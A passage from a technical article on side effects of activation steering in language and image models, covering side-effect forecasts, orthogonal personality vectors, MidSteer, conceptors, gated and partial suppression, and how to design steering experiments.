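Angles between vectors can still help with other predictions. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) studied sparse autoencoders, which re-express an activation as a combination of a few features chosen from thousands. Features whose directions had many close neighbours needed a smaller push to raise a model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points. The rank correlation was −0.55 in Gemma-2-9B but only about −0.2 in Llama-3.1-8B. Khan's group suggests that a push along one feature also activates its neighbours, some of which promote refusal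 too. If so, the features that are easiest to steer may also have the widest side effects, but the group did not measure side effects.

### Forecasts from ordinary text

Ong's group forecast the side effects by separating the vector that produces a behaviour from the vector that reads it. Their prediction for the effect of steering behaviour i on behaviour j is

⟨Wv_i, r_j⟩,

where the angle brackets denote the inner product. The vector v_i is the steering vector, which the experimenter adds in a middle layer. The matrix W estimates what that vector becomes four to five layers later, and r_j is a linear probe that predicts the score for behaviour j from the activation there. Exchanging i and j gives ⟨Wv_j, r_i⟩, which can have the opposite sign.

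The researchers fitted W and the probes to 1,288–2,039 replies generated without steering. The forecast therefore needs no steered replies and can cover behaviours that have a probe but no working steering vector. They tested it by setting aside the measured effects for some behaviours, either as the steered behaviour or as the affected one, and predicting them. They included only affected behaviours that the probes could recognize reliably.

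The table gives the range of rank correlations between predicted and measured effects, over three models and both kinds of test.

| Method | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.14–0.28 |
| Cosine similarity after whitening | 0.21–0.32 |
| Inner product of steering vector and probe, without W | 0.22–0.34 |
| Forecast with W | 0.27–0.39 |
| Actual steering, with the activations read by the same probes | 0.27–0.45 |
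| Effects copied from the most similar behaviour already measured | 0.32–0.52 |
| Estimated limit from measurement noise | 0.79–0.91 |

Steering the model and applying the probes to its activations predicted side effects only slightly better than the forecast did, so most of the remaining error comes from the probes. They learned to recognize behaviours in ordinary text, and steered activations may look different. An experimenter who has already measured similar behaviours can also predict side effects better than the forecast by reusing those results.

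The forecast was more useful for predicting whether a behaviour would increase or decrease. Among the tenth of effects it predicted to be largest, it got the sign right 68%, 78% and 71% of the time in the three models, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common sign. But cosine similarity was right for 66%, 75% and 67% of the effects in its own top tenth, a difference within the noise. The forecast has clearer advantages in ranking effects and in covering behaviours that have no steering vector.

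Predicting the size of an effect mostly requires knowing which behaviours are easy to change. Behaviours that had changed a lot under other vectors tended to change again, and ranking them by their average past change found the largest effects more reliably than the forecast did. Flagging the tenth of effects with the largest forecasts caught only 18–23% of the effects that were actually largest, while flagging half caught 62–69%. A forecast can therefore help researchers decide what to test first, but testing only what it flags would miss many large side effects.

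All these results depend on scores from a language model. Those scores largely matched a second model's, but a human rater agreed closely with them on only four of the 15 behaviours checked.

### Orthogonal personality vectors

If overlap between steering vectors caused the side effects, making the vectors orthogonal should prevent them. Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026) tested this in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, using the Big Five personality traits in Llama-3-8B and Ministral-8B. They compared the original vectors with several adjusted sets, including one in which all five were exactly orthogonal.

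A language model rated each steered model's interview answers from 1 to 5 on every trait. The table shows the difference in each trait's rating between steering the trait up and steering it down in Llama, along with the largest change in any other trait.

| Steered trait | Target, original vectors | Largest side effect | Target, orthogonal vectors | Largest side effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.1 | −3.5 (neuroticism) | 2.9 | −3.0 (neuroticism) |
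| Conscientiousness | 2.9 | −2.9 (neuroticism) | 2.9 | 2.6 (agreeableness) |
| Extraversion | 3.0 | −3.1 (neuroticism) | 3.0 | −2.5 (neuroticism) |
| Agreeableness | 3.3 | 2.8 (conscientiousness) | 3.7 | −3.1 (neuroticism) |
| Neuroticism | 3.1 | −3.1 (agreeableness) | 3.2 | −3.1 (agreeableness) |

The side effects remained almost as large as the intended effects. With either set of vectors, steering Ministral toward neuroticism changed extraversion more than neuroticism. Orthogonal vectors also seemed to reduce fluency. For openness, the fluency score fell from 5.0 to about 4.4 when steering up and from 3.8 to about 2.8 when steering down, although the 5.0 and 3.8 came from an earlier study.

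The table with thoroughness and uncertainty disclosure shows how this can happen, since its steering vectors were already orthogonal. Making the steering vector orthogonal to the vector used to read the other behaviour would remove the side effect there. Removing the component of (1, 0) along (0.4, 1) gives about (0.86, −0.34), which still raises thoroughness by 1.03 but no longer changes uncertainty disclosure. In a real network, the result would depend on how accurate the probe is, and later layers could introduce new effects.

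Some of the remaining interference may also come from how people use language. An answer that sounds anxious may sound less agreeable, so the judge could lower both scores for the same words. In that case, no adjustment to the vectors could separate the traits.

Training vectors to work together can prevent a different kind of interference. Adding one vector changes the activations in later layers, so a second vector made from unsteered activations may no longer work as intended. In *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026) trained each new probe on a mixture of unsteered activations and activations steered with the earlier vectors at random strengths. Because those shifts were unrelated to the new trait's labels, the probe learned a direction that they hardly affected.

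With these vectors, Llama-3-8B could become more extraverted, less agreeable and more neurotic at once. Chaining independently trained vectors made its text incoherent before the traits had changed much. The replies were at most 20 tokens long, so the experiment doesn't test whether the combination stays stable in longer text. The method helps several intended changes coexist, but it doesn't ensure that a single vector changes only one trait, which is the problem Bhandari's group studied.

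### Switching one alternative for another

Side effects can also come from applying the same operation to activations that don't need it. Suppose an experimenter wants an image generator to draw motorcycles instead of horses. One simple method reflects the activation h, using a contrast vector s of length 1 that points from motorcycles to horses:

h′ = h − 2(h · s)s.

This reverses the activation's component along s, which turns horses into motorcycles but also motorcycles into horses.

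*MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) derives two methods that make such a switch while changing the activations as little as possible on average. Both use an affine map, which multiplies the activation by a matrix and adds a constant vector. They build on LEACE, an earlier method that erases a concept by making its label uncorrelated with every part of the activation. The first method, LEACE-Switch, reverses the correlation instead of removing it, so it also switches in both directions. The second, also called MidSteer, gives the source concept the correlations that the target concept had before.

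The formula for MidSteer is easiest to understand after centring and whitening the activations. If u and w are the covariances of the activation x with the source and target labels, then

f(x) = x + (u · x / |u|²)(w − u).

The fraction measures how much of the source concept the activation contains. An activation equal to u becomes w, and an activation at right angles to u doesn't change. Activations for motorcycles therefore stay the same if they have no component along the horse direction.

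Gaintseva's group tested the methods on SDXL, an image generator. The table shows how well the images matched the word "motorcycle". Higher scores mean a better match.

| Method | Prompts for horses | Prompts for motorcycles |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 49.1 | 70.7 |
| Reflection | 69.5 | 52.9 |
| LEACE-Switch | 68.8 | 53.3 |
| MidSteer | 68.7 | 70.7 |

Reflection, LEACE-Switch and MidSteer all turned horses into motorcycles, but only MidSteer preserved the motorcycles that were already there. LEACE-Switch and MidSteer changed images of cows, pigs and dogs by about the same amount, and less than reflection did. MidSteer's main advantage over LEACE-Switch was therefore in preserving motorcycles.

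That protection depends on the set of alternatives. If the data contain only two, such as true and false statements, every increase in one label is a decrease in the other. Then w = −u, and MidSteer becomes the same two-way switch as LEACE-Switch. With n alternatives arranged as a regular simplex, an activation for the target moves 1/(n − 1) of the way toward the source, which is halfway with three alternatives and 5% of the way with 21. Experimenters using this method to turn lies into honest answers should therefore include other kinds of text when estimating the map, because with only honest and dishonest examples it would also turn honest answers into lies.

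Another experiment tested switching Llama-2-7B-chat from toxicity to helpfulness. At the highest strength, MidSteer lowered the toxicity score from 0.371 to 0.281, but the helpfulness score stayed at 0.117. Reflection-style steering at the same strength raised toxicity slightly, to 0.380, and reduced helpfulness to 0.029. MidSteer was clearly safer here, but it suppressed toxicity without increasing helpfulness. In SDXL, by contrast, switching from violence to peace lowered the violence score from 99.6 to 6.0 and raised the peace score from 71.8 to 94.0.

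### Conceptors for concepts with two poles

A single vector may leave out much of how a model represents a concept such as sentiment, which depends on vocabulary, grammar and the structure of a whole text. A conceptor is a matrix that keeps the directions in which a set of activations is strong and shrinks the others. If R is the average of xxᵀ over those activations, the conceptor is

C = R(R + a⁻²I)⁻¹,

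where I is the identity matrix and a is a setting called the aperture. Along a main direction of R with strength σ, the conceptor multiplies the activation by σ/(σ + a⁻²). With a = 1, it keeps 90% of a direction with strength 9, 50% of one with strength 1 and 9% of one with strength 0.1.

In *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors*, Postmus and Abreu (2024) made a separate conceptor for each of several simple tasks. They multiplied the activation by the conceptor and a constant instead of adding a vector. With this method, GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, gave the correct antonym of a word 52% of the time, compared with 21% when they added an average activation and 31% when they centred that average first. They did not examine the effect on the model's overall capabilities.

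*Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues, 2026) calculates one conceptor from the combined activations for both poles of a concept, such as positive and negative sentiment. In two Gemma models, the ten main directions of the combined activations contained at least 95% of the difference-of-means vector for sentiment. The ten main directions for either pole alone contained only about 10%, because the vector runs from one pole to the other.

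However, the combined conceptor doesn't distinguish between the poles, because swapping the labels "positive" and "negative" leaves R, and therefore C, unchanged. Multiplying by C can preserve or emphasize sentiment, but making a reply positive instead of negative requires something else to specify the direction. The complementary matrix, I − C, suppresses both poles, so it is better suited to making text neutral than to replacing one sentiment with the other.

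The study also measured how much the main directions of different concepts overlapped, on a scale from 0 to 1. Sentiment overlapped with political leaning by about 0.19 and with depression by about 0.34. Removing the whole sentiment subspace would therefore probably disturb the representation of depression more than that of political leaning. In steering tests, conceptors produced degenerate text in 13% of outputs, compared with 58% for methods that add vectors. This is a substantial advantage for fluency, but fluent replies can still show unwanted changes in other behaviours.

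### Subtracting only what is present

Subtracting a vector can promote concepts unrelated to the experimenter's aim. For example, subtracting Claude's "happy" vector, described earlier, directly favours "anger" and "angry". If the text wasn't happy to begin with, this could make it angrier instead of more neutral.

One remedy is to subtract no more of the concept than the activation contains. If d is the concept's direction, with length 1, and zero represents neutral text, a gated subtraction is

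h′ = h − min(α, max(0, h · d)) d.

Suppose we subtract the "happy" direction with strength α = 5 from an activation whose component along it is 3. Ordinary subtraction changes the component to −2, while gated subtraction stops at 0. If the component is already −1, gated subtraction doesn't change it. Removing a positive "happy" component can still make the words it suppressed more likely, but gated subtraction doesn't raise them above their level in neutral text.

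Limiting side effects requires a direction that represents the target concept and little else. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail et al., 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a model trained with such directions built in. A layer just before its output represents text in terms of more than 33,000 named concepts. Each logit is an exact sum of contributions, so an experimenter can calculate which words a concept directly favours and disfavours before suppressing it. The model also carries information outside the named concepts, so setting a concept to zero may not remove every trace of it.

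Ordinary neurons often respond to several alternatives, and switching one off affects them all. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) developed a form of partial suppression that depends on each neuron's current value. They use examples of every alternative to estimate the probability that this value came from the alternative they want to remove, then multiply the value by 1 minus that probability. If a neuron's value is three times as common in sports news as in each of three other topics, the probability of sports is 3/6, so they halve the value. They leave the value unchanged when it is far outside the neuron's usual range for sports.

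They tested this on several sets of labels, including the four news topics world, sports, business and science. They measured selectivity as the drop in accuracy on the suppressed label minus the average drop on the others, and calculated the same difference for the model's confidence. The table shows the results for Gemma-2-2B, using either its own neurons or the features of a sparse autoencoder.

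| Method | Selectivity, accuracy | Selectivity, confidence | Increase in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons switched off | 0.096 | 0.080 | 16.9 |
| Neurons partly suppressed | 0.347 | 0.266 | 0.4 |
| Autoencoder features switched off | 0.602 | 0.006 | 4.8 |
| Autoencoder features partly suppressed | 0.601 | 0.442 | 0.2 |

Partially suppressing neurons was more selective than switching them off, and it did much less damage to the model's predictions of ordinary text. With autoencoder features, the two methods were equally selective when measured by accuracy, but switching features off reduced the model's confidence about as much on the other topics as on the suppressed one.

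The average over the other topics can hide a large effect on one of them. If accuracy falls by 70 points on sports, 30 on world news and 0 on business and science, the selectivity is 0.60. It is also 0.60 if accuracy falls by 70 on sports and 10 on each of the others. The score also doesn't show which labels replace "sports", or whether one sibling gained most of the predictions.

### Testing a set of alternatives

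To find out how steering affects every member of a set, an experimenter has to measure each one separately. If the set is French, Spanish, German and English, the possible outcomes should also include "none of these", because a reply may switch to Italian, and "more than one", because it may mix French and Spanish. The experimenter should also count readable text in another language separately from gibberish. Otherwise, a damaged model could look like one that has successfully suppressed the four languages.

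The prompts should include some that normally lead to each language and some that leave the choice open. The experimenter should report results for each group separately, since the same vector may promote Spanish when the model starts in English but suppress it when the model starts in Spanish.

Tests should apply each vector at several positive and negative strengths, from barely noticeable to strong enough to damage the text. The results should include the effect at each strength and the number of prompts that switched, because a single slope can hide a sibling concept that rises before it falls, or one that rises whether the vector is added or subtracted.

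Because side effects can be asymmetric, the experimenter should also steer toward each language in turn. With four vectors, eight strengths, 100 prompts and four replies per prompt, this takes 12,800 replies, plus 400 without steering. That is about a tenth of what Ong's group generated for each model. For each vector and strength, the experimenter compares four outcomes (the three siblings and "none of these") with the unsteered model, which gives 128 comparisons. If steering had no effect, about six would be significant at the 5% level by chance, so the analysis needs to correct for multiple comparisons.

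Counting the languages in the replies isn't enough to measure rare alternatives. If Spanish appears in none of 400 independent replies, its true rate could still be as high as about 0.7%. The experimenter should also record the probabilities of words from each language, and of unrelated symbols or numbers, at a fixed point in the reply. Comparing Spanish words with the unrelated symbols or numbers helps to distinguish suppression of Spanish from a drop that occurs because other words gained probability in the softmax.

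Adding random vectors of the same length as the steering vector shows how much of the change comes from disturbing the model in general. The experimenter should choose the layer and strength on one set of prompts and report results on another, because the setting that works best on the first set will have done so partly by chance.

The same design works for honesty if the outcomes are correct answers, errors, hedges and refusals. The questions then need to be split into those the model can answer when it isn't under pressure to lie and those it can't. For harmful requests, the outcomes would be compliance, refusal, a safe and useful answer, and evasion. The prompts should include harmless requests that sound dangerous.
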